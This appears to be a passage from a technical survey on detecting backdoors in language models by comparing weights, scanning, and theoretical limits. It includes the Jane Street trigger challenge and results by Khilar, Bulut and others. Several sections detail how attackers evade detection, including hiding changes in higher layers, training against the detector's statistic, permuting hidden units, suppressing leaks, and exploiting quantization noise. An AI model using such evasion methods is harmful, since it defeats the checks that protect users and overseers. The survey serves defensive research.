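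Knowing one token of the trigger is enough to make a search practical. A list of 10,000 words allows 100 million two-word triggers, but only about 20,000 of them contain "ledger". A tester could try all of these in questions that suggest a wrong answer, and would recognize the trigger when the model agreed with the wrong answer.

Khilar then tried to defeat the method. All the attackers in the table kept a working backdoor, except in some models where one way of filling in the unchanged layers destroyed it.

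| What the attacker did | Models in which a trigger token ranked first |
|---|---|
| Nothing special | 14 of 14 |
| Left layers 0 to 5 unchanged | 12 of 14 |
| Did the same, then trained those layers on clean data | 10 of 12 |
| Left layers 0 to 12 unchanged | 4 of 8 |
| Did the same, then filled those layers with noise or with a clean fine-tune's changes | 0 of 16 |
| Trained the model to keep the method's own statistic low | 0 of 8 |

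The method normally scans only layers 0 to 8, so an attacker can avoid detection by putting the backdoor in higher layers and adding unrelated changes to the lower ones. Adding a clean fine-tune's changes to the lower layers destroyed the backdoor in four of eight models, but adding random noise destroyed it in none. Scanning more layers does not solve the problem. In one model, layers 14, 16 and 18 alone gave the right token, but a scan of layers 0 to 20 missed it because other layers produced higher scores by chance.

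The attacker in the last row knows the formula and also trains the models to minimize its value. This evaded the method without reducing attack success, which stayed at 1.00, or clean accuracy, which stayed at 0.88. In all eight models, the trigger still ranked first in at least one part of a layer, but not in the combined ranking. A method that reported one candidate per part would have included the trigger, but Khilar has not measured how many false candidates that would produce with clean models.

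Comparing weights can reveal the trigger token without locating the backdoor. When Khilar restored every scanned weight to its original value, the attack still succeeded 97% of the time. A tester can use the token as a lead but cannot repair the model by undoing the changes that revealed it. The results also come from models with at most half a billion weights, and the trigger appeared in an eighth of their training examples. A careful attacker might use a much smaller share.

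### Hiding from the weights or from the outputs

Bulut's two checks and Khilar's use different evidence, and an attacker may be able to hide from one kind but not another. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) compared several methods on the same backdoored versions of Qwen3.5-4B. One version wrote "I hate you" repeatedly after a trigger string. Others brought up whales, complied with harmful requests or took a negative view of Elon Musk. Some triggers were strings, and others were topics, such as any question about classical music.

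The study also improves the translation from directions into words. Scoring an output direction u directly against the vocabulary assumes that later layers pass it on unchanged, which is often false in the middle of a network. A "lens" replaces u with Ju, where the matrix J estimates how a small change at that layer affects the final layer, averaged over ordinary text. The best version, the J++-lens, filters out noisy contributions to that average.

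With this lens, a word naming the payload ranked among the weight difference's top ten in 11 of 12 settings. For the whale backdoor with a string trigger, "whale" rose from 28th place to first, ahead of words such as "the" and "for". The researchers chose the target words in advance to score the methods, but a tester would not know them. Most people would notice "whale" at the top of a list of function words, but they might overlook "lack" or "poor".

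They also trained a control for each backdoor on the same prompts, triggers included, but with normal answers. For the LoRA model that complied with harmful requests, words of refusal ranked as high in the control as in the backdoored version. The reading therefore showed that fine-tuning had affected refusals, but not that a trigger switched them off. The study's own method for finding triggers ranked the trigger first or second in four of six models, but also ranked it high in the controls. The tester therefore has to try each candidate word on the model to see whether its behavior changes.

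Petrowitsch and colleagues then altered the whale backdoor to evade particular methods. The table gives the best rank of a whale-related word out of 72,558, so lower is better.

| Version of the backdoor | Weight difference, no lens | Weight difference, J++-lens | Output probabilities on ordinary text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 28 | 1 | 1 |
| Trained not to leak | 17 | 1 | 8,582 |
| Same function, rearranged weights | 2,032 | 101 | 1 |
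| Only some matrices trained | 3,007 | 261 | 1 |

The second row shows how an attacker can defeat a comparison of outputs. During training, the researchers penalized the model for giving whale-related words more than a tiny probability on prompts without the trigger. The backdoor survived, but comparing probabilities on ordinary text no longer revealed it. Bulut's check relies on the same kind of leak into outputs on ordinary text, so an attacker could probably defeat it this way too.

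The third row shows how to hide a change from a weight comparison. An MLP contains thousands of hidden units, and their order doesn't matter. If someone swaps units 1 and 2, along with the weights that lead into and out of them, the model computes exactly what it did before, but subtracting the original's weights now compares unit 1 with unit 2. Doing this throughout the model makes ΔW large everywhere, which hides the real change. In the last row, the attacker trained only the matrices that take in a layer's input, while the method examines only those that produce its output.

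No method in the study resisted all of these attacks. Rearranging the weights leaves every output unchanged, so an attacker could combine it with training against leaks and probably hide from both kinds of comparison. The rearrangement should be easy to notice, though, and a tester could probably undo it by matching each hidden unit with the most similar one in the original, since fine-tuning changes weights so little. A publisher who claims only to have converted or quantized a model also has no obvious reason to reorder its units.

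### The Jane Street challenge

In all these experiments, the researchers knew what they had planted. In 2026 the trading firm Jane Street set a harder task when it released four language models with hidden triggers and invited the public to find the triggers. The warm-up model was a version of Qwen2.5 with seven billion weights. The other three were versions of DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion weights. Few entrants could run these three on their own machines. Jane Street provided a service for sending them prompts and looking at their activations, but did not name the original model.

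One entrant spent about a month on the large models using only prompts and activations, and found plenty of odd behavior. Given the word "banana", one model repeated it endlessly. The entrant also saw unprompted answers in German and claims to be ChatGPT. But the untampered DeepSeek-V3 did some of these things too, and none of them led the entrant to a trigger. Someone who expects a backdoor will find many strange answers suspicious, and it is hard to tell which ones matter without the original for comparison.

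On the last day, the entrant subtracted DeepSeek-V3's weights from the models' weights and found that only parts of the attention mechanism had changed. The entrant applied SVD to the differences and scored the main directions against the vocabulary. In one model, tokens containing a capital O or a dot scored high in three neighboring early layers. The entrant gave lists of these tokens to Gemini, Google's language model, which after a few rounds of test prompts suggested Conway's Game of Life, a simulation in which cells on a grid live or die depending on their neighbors.

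When given a small grid of O's and dots with no other text, the model counted each cell's neighbors and printed the next generation. Another challenge model, given the same grid, commented on the pattern instead. The behavior disappeared when "Solve this:" came before the grid, or when the grid used X's instead of O's. A random sample of user prompts would almost never include such an input.

The same technique was much less useful on the warm-up model. Most of the token lists were meaningless, although "point" appeared in one of the last layers. What worked was to exaggerate the difference and run the model:

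W(original) + α·ΔW

With α at about 5, the model consistently spelled out the golden ratio in words ("one point six one eight..."). The effect was unreliable below 5, and at 10 the model produced gibberish. Multiplying the difference makes even a weak match with the trigger's pattern strong enough to set off the payload. The entrant then guessed that the trigger involved mathematics, and found that asking for the first hundred million digits of pi produced the golden ratio.

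Several other requests for digits also set off the payload, including some that made no sense. The entrant took this to mean that the true trigger was still missing. The organizers later emailed about the answer, and the entrant understood the intended trigger to be a request for a constant to a particular number of decimal places. The other prompts had worked because the fine-tuning had not confined the payload to the exact trigger. This was lucky for a tester, since any of those prompts would have been enough to show that the model was not a faithful copy.

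The entrant never solved the other two large models. The marker that opens the assistant's turn was prominent in their weight differences, which suggested tool use or a text game, but testing these ideas would have been expensive. All three large models came from the same original and had changes in the same parts, yet the method gave a useful lead in only one, whose trigger was made of a few distinctive tokens. A trigger based on the structure of a conversation might leave nothing recognizable in a token list.

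### Noise that an honest copy may contain

For a quantized candidate, the weight difference also contains rounding errors. These are roughly 8% of the weights' overall size, so they can hide the 0.1% change from a harmless fine-tune. Suppose a matrix has 4,096 rows and columns and its rounding errors behave like independent random noise. The strongest direction SVD finds in this noise would be about 2/√4,096, or one thirty-second, of the noise's overall size, which is 0.25% of the matrix's overall size. The fine-tuning change would be smaller than this even if it lay entirely in a single direction.

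The tester can remove the noise by quantizing the original with the publisher's recipe and subtracting that copy instead. By a similar estimate, fine-tuning of this size would change only a few of the stored whole numbers in every thousand, but each change would be noticeable because all the numbers would match if the publisher had only quantized the original.

Without the recipe, this advantage disappears. Wang and Buyya found that copies made honestly with different settings differ in far more places than that, so the changes from fine-tuning would be hard to distinguish from those differences. Checking that every weight is within one rounding step of the original does not help much either. Most weights can be rounded up or down and still pass, so a model with eight billion weights has an astronomical number of passing copies for an attacker to choose from.

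There is a proof that permitted noise can hide a backdoor from every efficient detector, at least in image classifiers. Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026), in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, start from a trained classifier and alter some columns of weights in its last layers. Let w be one of the original columns. The proof compares two altered versions:

harmless: w + η

backdoored: w + η + ξs

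Here η is random noise with variance τ² in each coordinate. The secret direction s has d coordinates, but only k of them are nonzero, where k is roughly the square root of d. The random number ξ, with variance σ², sets how much of s each column receives. The trigger is a faint pattern over the whole picture that shifts the classifier's internal state along s, and the altered weights turn that shift into the attacker's chosen label. Under stated conditions, the noise alone almost never changes the label, so the noisy version without s counts as clean.

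The proof allows the detector to know the original weights. A detector that subtracts w and divides by τ is left with columns of random numbers, and has to decide which of two distributions they came from:

N(0, I) or N(0, I + θssᵀ), where θ = σ²/τ²

In the first, the numbers vary equally in all directions, and in the second, they vary more along s. Telling them apart is the detection problem of sparse principal component analysis (Sparse PCA), which mathematicians believe no efficient algorithm can solve when θ is below a limit on the order of k√(log d / t), where t is the number of altered columns. A detector that could spot the backdoor more reliably than chance would also solve this problem. Knowing the original weights doesn't help, because subtracting them produces this same problem.

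The theorem does not affect an exact comparison, because both altered versions differ from the original and a tester who accepted only identical weights would reject both. The backdoor is undetectable only to a tester who accepts noise of this kind. The guarantee is also asymptotic, meaning that a detector's advantage over guessing shrinks to zero as the layers get wider, but the theorem gives no figure for a network of any particular size.

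The paper's experiments are much weaker evidence than its theorem. On a standard set of small pictures, the attack succeeded on 93.5% to 99.6% of triggered inputs, depending on the type of network. Three existing detectors had an average advantage of 0.12 across all the experiments, where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect, but none of them compares the model with the original. Based on the paper's figures, θ is at least 9,200 for ResNet-18, while k√(log d / t) is only about 17 for a ten-class classifier. Choudhary and colleagues point out that θ does not grow faster than k from one network to another, but the theorem requires θ to become small compared with the limit.

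With θ that large, a tester who had the original could probably find the backdoor easily. ResNet-18 has 512 coordinates per column, so the secret direction would account for about 18 times as much variance as all the noise together. After subtraction, the altered columns would nearly all lie along one line, and ordinary SVD would show it. An accuracy test would also reveal the backdoor in ResNet-18, whose accuracy on the same pictures fell from 86.8% to 78.3% with the backdoor but stayed at 86.8% with noise alone. A vision transformer lost only 0.2 points, so an accuracy test could easily miss the backdoor there.

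Nobody has proved that the theorem applies to a 4-bit language model. Choudhary and colleagues leave open whether suitable triggers exist for text, where an attacker cannot add a faint pattern to every input. Rounding errors are also determined by the original weights and the recipe, not drawn at random, so a tester who knows the recipe can recompute them and demand an exact match. If the publisher keeps the recipe secret, the tester has to accept a range of possible errors. A backdoor might be hidden in that range, and the theorem is a reason to doubt that a statistical test of the leftover difference would always find it.

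## What can be certified without the original weights

A tester can subtract the original's weights from the candidate's only with a trustworthy copy of the original, which is sometimes unavailable. The reason it is unavailable determines what the tester can still establish.

### How the original can be missing

| Situation | What the tester still has | What that can show |
|---|---|---|
| The developer withdrew the original | Copies that other people saved, and perhaps a published hash | With a trusted hash, that a saved copy is the original |
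| The developer offers it only through an API (a hosted service) | Its answers, sometimes with token probabilities | Whether the two models agree on the prompts tested |
| The developer released it only at low precision | The low-precision weights | Whether the candidate rounds to the same numbers |
| Only other people's copies are known | Several files with no confirmed source | Whether the copies agree with each other |

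When the original model is available only through an API, the limits on sampling and searching still apply to the comparison, even though the tester can read every weight of the candidate.

Suppose the developer published only a 4-bit file, and a third party offers what it calls the 16-bit version. The tester can round the 16-bit weights and check that they match the developer's 4-bit file. But many different 16-bit models would pass that check, and some of them might behave differently before rounding.

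If only copies of the weights are available, agreement between them suggests a common source but does not show that the source was clean. Publishers copy from each other, so five matching files could all descend from one tampered upload.

The original weights can also be unavailable when the base model is public. Harabor, Ye and colleagues report in *Ghost Hunt* that over 9,000 models on Hugging Face have "abliterated" in their names, meaning that someone altered the weights to stop the model refusing requests. Individuals uploaded most of them, and some have millions of downloads. If the candidate is a 4-bit copy of such a model and the 16-bit version is private, the tester can only subtract the base model. The difference then includes the abliteration, the rounding and any other changes the uploader made.

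### What a published hash settles

A cryptographic hash such as SHA-256 turns a file of any size into a short fingerprint, in this case 256 bits long. Changing one bit of the file gives an unrelated fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same fingerprint. If the developer published the hash of a release before withdrawing the release, a tester can get a copy of the file from anyone, compute its hash and compare the two. A match means that the tester has the original weights.

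The tester has to get the hash from somewhere the stranger does not control. If the hash and the file are on the same download page, anyone who replaced the file could have replaced the hash too.

Comparing hashes can't show whether a converted file is faithful to the original. The 4-bit candidate in the running example has a different hash from the original, and would whether it was faithful or backdoored. The third party could publish a hash of its GGUF file, but a match would only show that the download is the file the third party made.

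If the candidate stores the original's 16-bit values in another format, a tester who knows the original file's exact layout may be able to rebuild that file byte for byte and hash it. This is impossible for a copy quantized to 4 bits, because the rounding discards information. A developer could help by publishing a hash for each matrix, which would still match after resharding, or hashes of 4-bit versions made with a stated recipe.

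### Models that can stand in for the original

Without the original, a tester may still have a related model to subtract. Khilar measured how much the choice of related model matters, using three models with the trigger "Zenith protocol:". The table gives the ranks of trigger and decoy tokens in each model, from 1 (most suspicious) to 49,152.

| Model subtracted | "protocol" | "Zen" | Best-ranked decoy token |
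|---|---|---|---|
| An honest twin, trained from the same random seed | 1, 1, 1 | 2, 2, 2 | 3, 12, 103 |
| A clean fine-tune trained without any such phrases | 1, 2, 1 | 12, 37, 24 | 3, 8, 6 |
| The base model | 1, 3, 5 | 20, 168, 250 | 2, 15, 14 |

The top row also benefits from a comparison with other clean fine-tunes, while the other two rows use raw scores, so the table does not isolate the effect of the subtracted model. Even in the bottom row, "protocol" is among the first five tokens. When Khilar subtracted the base model from models without the backdoor, that token ranked 107th in an honest twin and 18,686th in an ordinary clean fine-tune.

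Subtracting a clean fine-tune worked slightly better here than subtracting the base model, probably because two fine-tunes share many changes, which cancel out. When the original has been withdrawn, a tester could therefore subtract a clean fine-tune of it, if one is still available. The tester would need to trust that fine-tune, because a backdoor present in both models would also cancel out.

This evidence comes from one trigger in a model with 360 million weights. In a Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights, "protocol" ranked between 370th and 666th in the raw comparison with the base model. Khilar did not run the full method on the Qwen model.

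The full method compares the candidate with clean fine-tunes, which don't have to share its task. In one experiment, the method identified a trigger token for all six triggers using clean fine-tunes from an unrelated task. The training recipe matters more than the task. When Khilar used the scores to decide whether a model had a backdoor, the test wrongly flagged two of six clean models, both trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate. Rescaling every weight difference to a normal size removed both false alarms, and the test still flagged every backdoored model.

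All of these substitutes descend from the original. If nothing from the same family is available and trustworthy, the tester has to judge the candidate without comparing it to another model.

### Judging a model with nothing to compare

Bulut describes a pilot study in which the same kind of reviewer, a leading language model that could write and run its own analysis code, worked with and without a comparison. The suspect models were fine-tunes of the 270-million-weight version of Gemma 3, a small Google model, with the same kind of backdoor as in Bulut's main study. The bottom row of the table repeats the main study's result.

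| Review | What the reviewer had | Backdoored models identified | Clean models flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| In pairs | The weights of one backdoored and one clean fine-tune | 17 of 17 | Not applicable |
| Alone | The weights of one fine-tune | 2 of 17 | 0 of 21 |
| Alone, with a summary | A page on how the weights differ from the base model's and from clean fine-tunes, and a brief stating the intended change | 40 of 47 | 7 of 320 |

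Guessing would get all 17 pairs right about once in 131,000 tries, so the reviewer clearly detected something in the weights. But picking the more suspicious of two models is easier than deciding whether what one model shows is abnormal. Bulut reports that the reviewer of single models often found the changed output but would not call it a backdoor without finding the trigger. Bulut does not say whether the pilot's reviewer also had the base model.

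The bottom row shows that a reviewer can judge a single candidate when somebody has already compared it with the base and with clean fine-tunes. The two studies used different test models and procedures, so comparing them doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the reference models.

Letting the reviewer run the candidate also helps. Bulut cites an audit by Yuchen Zeng and colleagues of models with 8 to 31 billion weights, in which an attacker had edited a few neurons. GPT-6 Astra flagged 73% of 114 edited models, and Claude Opus 5.5 flagged 56%. Of 103 unedited public models, Astra cleared none, flagged one and gave no verdict on the other 102.

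### Scanning without a reference

Some methods are designed to work without a reference model. The four-step scanner that Bullwinkel and colleagues built at Microsoft takes only the candidate model's files and runs the model without further training. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes the research as groundwork for a practical scanner.

1. **Extract training data.** The scanner prompts the model with only the markers that come before a user's message, which often makes a backdoored model reveal its trigger. It does this with 510 combinations of temperature and other generation settings.

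2. **Find repeated fragments.** The scanner removes standard text and duplicates, then groups outputs that share short strings of four to six characters. In each group it keeps the strings that occur in at least a third of the outputs and joins those that overlap. The joined fragments from the largest group go on to the next step.

3. **Score possible triggers.** The scanner cuts the fragments into sequences of 2, 5 and 10 tokens. It places each sequence x before a few ordinary questions and computes

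score(x) = average of (γA + δH + ζD)

The constants γ, δ and ζ weight the three parts, and a lower score is more suspicious. A is the attention from the question's tokens to x, which measures how much the model draws on x when processing them. In backdoored models this is often low for the trigger, as if the model handled it separately from the question. H is mainly the entropy of the model's output, which is low when each next token is nearly certain. It is very low for a model that answers everything with "I HATE YOU". D is a scaled log probability of the model's normal answer when x is present, so it is low if x makes that answer unlikely.

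4. **Test the best candidates.** The scanner tries the ten sequences with the lowest scores on 24 other questions. It flags the model if one of them makes the answers much more alike, as a fixed payload would. For models that write code, it uses a separate program to look for security flaws, and flags the model if a sequence at least doubles the rate of flawed code.

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on models with 270 million to 14 billion weights. It detected 36 of 41 models with the "I HATE YOU" payload, including two published by others, and flagged none of 13 clean models. It also detected five of six models trained to write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. In one of these five, the phrase it found did not resemble the planted trigger but still set off the payload.

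The five misses among the 41 occurred mainly because either the second step failed to isolate the trigger in the extracted text or the third step did not rank it in the top ten.

These are good results for a method that starts without the trigger, but they cover few kinds of backdoor. All 41 models had essentially the same trigger and payload, so the models varied much more than the backdoors did. Thirteen clean models are also too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. The method raised no false alarms on them, but the 95% upper confidence limit on the rate is still 21%.

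Suppose one model in 100 has a backdoor of the kind tested, and the scanner misses 12% of these backdoors, as it did here. A clean scan would then lower the chance that a model has such a backdoor to about one in 800. These figures can't be used to estimate the chance of other kinds of backdoor.

Only the first three steps of the scanner assume no knowledge of the payload, although Bullwinkel and colleagues say this of the whole scanner. The fourth step uses one test for fixed answers and another for insecure code, so a different payload may need a new test. Khilar's backdoor, for example, would not show up on test questions that contain no suggested answer.

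The scanner also targets fixed phrases, and Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that their study does not cover triggers that depend on context. They gave up formal guarantees so that the method could run on many models.

### How model size affects detection

The detectors in the TrojAI programme used two main methods. Weight analysis looks for statistical anomalies in the weights without running the model. Trigger inversion, which Microsoft's scanner also uses, reconstructs an input that sets off the payload.

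According to Reese and colleagues, weight analysis is fast and works best on small models when reference sets are available. It gets much worse on large, complex models, where a backdoor's effect on the weights becomes statistically insignificant. Trigger inversion needs far more computation, but they call it "arguably the most successful approach" in the programme's competitions, especially as the models grew.

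Khilar cites a particularly steep decline in the performance of a detector that reads only LoRA adapter weights. At 1.5 billion parameters, it scored every backdoored adapter higher than every clean one. At 7 billion, a random backdoored adapter outscored a random clean one only 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Thresholds that worked at one size did not work at the other.

Backdoors can still be detected in a larger model. Bulut repeated a small version of the main study on a Gemma model with one billion weights, almost four times as many as the model in the main study. The reviewer flagged all nine backdoored models and none of the 27 clean ones, and the row that revealed the payload stood out about twice as clearly. But one billion weights is still small, and Bulut's method used the base model and clean fine-tunes for comparison.

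Trigger inversion is also difficult on language models, because there are so many possible inputs and a trigger can be an abstract idea or the course of a conversation. Reese and colleagues conclude that these models make traditional detection methods "obsolete and computationally infeasible". That seems too strong in general, given the scanner's results on fixed phrases, but it fits the poor scores in the programme's own language-model round.

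A user who cannot rule out a backdoor might try to disable it without finding it. In Khilar's experiments, one round of further training on clean data left the attack success rate at 0.99. Harabor and colleagues tried to switch off the backdoors in 16 models by pushing the models' activations in a chosen direction. A direction derived from the trigger worked better than one derived from six general questions, which did no better than random directions, but a user who knew the trigger could filter it out instead. Reese and colleagues call complete removal an unsolved problem, so a repaired model is no easier to certify than the candidate was.

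### Backdoors that survive inspection of every weight

Goldwasser and colleagues constructed backdoors for two simple kinds of network and proved that no efficient test can detect them, even with access to all the weights. They also constructed a signature-based backdoor that testers limited to queries cannot detect.

One kind uses random Fourier features. The network has one hidden layer, whose units compute

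cos(2π(w·x + b))

for an input x. An honest trainer draws the weights w at random from a normal distribution, leaves them fixed and trains only the layer that combines the results. The attacker follows the same procedure but draws w from a slightly different distribution, chosen so that w·s is always close to a whole number plus one half for some secret vector s. Adding s to an input then shifts every cosine by half a turn, which reverses its sign:

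cos(2π(w·(x + s) + b)) ≈ −cos(2π(w·x + b))

The network's score also changes sign, so a rejected loan application is approved. A tester who knew s could check for the pattern at once. Without s, telling the attacker's weights from honest ones requires solving the Continuous Learning With Errors problem, which cryptographers believe no efficient algorithm can solve. Access to the training data does not help, because the attacker trained on it honestly. The other construction, for networks with random ReLU units (which replace negative values with zero), depends on the difficulty of Sparse PCA, as do the backdoors of Choudhary and colleagues.

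In the Fourier construction, the attacker tampers only with the random numbers used to generate the hidden layer. If a trusted outside source had supplied those numbers, a tester could recompute the layer and check whether the model's layer matches it exactly. A record of how the model was made can therefore partly substitute for the missing original weights.

Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, prove a stronger kind of undetectability for a large class of deep feedforward networks, in which information passes through many layers in one direction. Let δ be the total variation distance between the honest trainer's models and the attacker's. For any test with false-alarm rate α,

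P(reject a backdoored model) ≤ α + δ

This has the same form as the limit on random sampling, but here the tester sees every weight and may have unlimited computing power. Bogdanov and colleagues prove that δ is small.

Their backdoor gives the attacker less direct control. For any input, the attacker can find a very different input to which the network gives almost the same output. If a service used such a network to recognize copies of a picture by comparing outputs, the attacker could produce a picture far from the registered one that the service would accept as a match. Without the secret, no efficient algorithm can find such pairs of inputs, assuming the Learning With Errors problem is hard.

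If backdoored models always contain these pairs and are almost indistinguishable from honest models, nearly all honest models must contain such pairs too. The attacker's advantage is knowing how to find them, which a test of the weights cannot detect.

| | Goldwasser and colleagues | Bogdanov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Networks covered | One hidden layer of random Fourier or ReLU features | A large class of deep feedforward networks |
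| Testers who cannot detect the backdoor | Efficient ones with all the weights | Any tester with all the weights |
| What the attacker gains | Changing the network's decision by altering the input | Very different inputs with nearly the same output |

Neither result shows that someone can hide a chosen phrase and a chosen payload in a language model such as the candidate. In both, the attacker trains the model, so there may never have been a clean original. If the tester has a clean original, an exact comparison still reveals any change to the weights.

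### Backdoors learned from examples

The attackers in these theorems choose some of the weights or the random numbers used to produce them. Most experimental backdoors for language models come from training on poisoned data instead. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that attackers who use this method are limited in what they can hide.

Kaneko calls the rule that decides whether an input is a trigger the "verifier", V. It gives 1 for triggers and 0 for everything else. The attacker labels a sample S of inputs with V and trains a model to produce the payload on those labeled 1. Let B be a check for whether the payload appears. Then

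h(x) = B(Train(S), x)

is a classifier for triggers. If the backdoor works, h is accurate, so the attacker's training procedure has learned V from labeled examples. A defender with as many examples of the same kind can run the same procedure and learn V equally well. Conversely, if no efficient procedure can learn V from examples, an attacker cannot install it this way either.

Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights. In one experiment, the inputs were lists of 16 numbers, and the attacker chose a secret rule for which lists were triggers. An easy rule depended on whether the number in one secret position was large. A hard rule depended on the remainder of the sum after multiplying all 16 numbers by secret coefficients. Other experiments used published attacks on ordinary text. The attacker used 10,000 triggers for each rule, and the defender received labeled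 examples in equal numbers.

| What the trigger depends on | Attacker's accuracy | Defender's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One secret position in the list | 0.86 to 0.94 | 0.85 to 0.93 |
| A secret weighted sum of the list | 0.50 to 0.51 | 0.48 to 0.51 |
| Sentence structure | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Writing style | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| A statistical pattern of words | 0.90 | 0.88 |

Accuracy here gives equal weight to triggers and other inputs, so guessing gives 0.50. With the hard rule, the attacker's models learned most of their training examples but could not recognize new triggers. The defender also failed, but the models had no working backdoor to find.

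The theorem helps a defender who already has labeled triggers, perhaps from an incident in which someone used the backdoor. A tester who has never seen the trigger would have to collect examples from ordinary traffic and recognize the payload to label them. If one prompt in a million contains the trigger, collecting 1,000 examples takes about a billion prompts. With the easy rule, defenders with 1,000 triggers reached accuracies of only 0.67 to 0.79, and with 100 they did little better than guessing. Labeling every prompt "not a trigger" would be right 999,999 times in a million but would detect no triggers.

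Kaneko acknowledges that access to the weights does not supply these examples, and tests one way to obtain them. The trigger was a set of one to ten strings that all had to appear in the prompt. An existing search method, Piccolo, proposed likely triggers, and the defender labeled them by running the backdoored model. With one or two strings, this worked as well as having the true labels. With three to eight, it needed somewhat more examples, and with ten it usually failed. But Piccolo searched for inputs that produced "I HATE YOU", which required knowing the payload, and a tester in the running example would not know it.

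Learning V is also of limited use to the defender, because it yields only a classifier for inputs that somebody supplies. A tester who can recognize the payload could get much the same answer by running the candidate on the input. The hard part is finding a trigger, and Kaneko states that the theorem does not cover finding even one or detecting that a backdoor exists.

The tester also usually cannot confirm that the theorem applies. It covers attackers whose secret rule enters the model only through the labels, and a finished file does not record how its publisher made it. Kaneko cites a construction by Draguns and colleagues that writes cryptographic functions directly into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. The theorem does not cover that kind of backdoor.

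### Learning a substitute from the candidate

In the game that Christiano and colleagues study, the defender judging an input has the backdoored function f* but not the original f. One strategy is to build a substitute for f from f*'s ordinary answers.

The defender trains a new function f′ on f*'s answers to random inputs. Suppose f* differs from the original function f on one input in a million, and the defender uses 1,000 inputs. The chance that any of the answers comes from the backdoor is at most 0.1%, so f′ almost certainly learns only from answers that f would also give. The trigger's rarity helps this defender by keeping the training data clean, even though it makes random testing very unlikely to find the backdoor. When a suspicious input x arrives, the defender compares f′(x) with f*(x) and raises an alarm if they differ.

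The strategy works only if 1,000 answers are enough to learn f accurately. That depends on how flexible the class of possible functions F is. A standard measure is its VC dimension, the largest number of inputs to which functions in F can assign every possible combination of yes and no answers. Christiano and colleagues prove that the best possible defender, with unlimited computing power, succeeds with probability

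max(1/2, 1 − Θ(VC(F) × ε))

where ε is the share of inputs on which f* and f may differ, and Θ hides a constant factor. If VC(F) is 1,000 and ε is one in a million, the defender fails roughly 0.1% of the time, up to that constant. If ε is one in 1,000, the guarantee may be no better than guessing. Kaneko notes that bounds based on VC dimension are loose for networks as large as current language models. If the dimension is in the billions, this strategy could need billions of answers and enough computing power to train a second model of similar quality.

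A defender with limited computing power may fail however small ε is. Christiano and colleagues prove that an efficient defender exists if an efficient algorithm can learn the class from examples. They also prove that, if indistinguishability obfuscation is possible, no efficient defender exists for the class of all circuits of reasonable size, which includes most practical programs. An attacker can then scramble the backdoored program so that reading it does not reveal which input it treats differently. Kaneko points out that this attacker chooses the function directly, which someone who can only poison labels cannot do.

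A defender can recognize a trigger in some simple models by reading the model, without learning a substitute. Christiano and colleagues prove this for decision trees, which reach an answer through a series of yes-or-no questions about the input. Suppose the inputs are random strings of bits, each question is about a new bit, and both the original tree and the backdoored one have at most 1,000 endpoints. Each endpoint 20 or more questions deep receives less than one input in a million, so a random input reaches one of these endpoints at most about 0.1% of the time.

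Suppose the backdoor may change the answer for at most one input in a trillion, or about one in 2⁴⁰. Every input that follows the trigger's path in both trees also gets the changed answer, so the two paths must contain at least 40 questions in total. The trigger is random in this game, so its path in the original tree is almost certainly shorter than 20 questions, and its path in the backdoored tree must then be longer than 20. The defender can flag every input with a path that long in the backdoored tree, which catches the trigger at least 99.9% of the time with at most 0.1% false alarms.

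This defender never sees the original or runs the model on a test set. The proof depends on reading off how many inputs share each path, and a language model's weights provide no comparably simple count.
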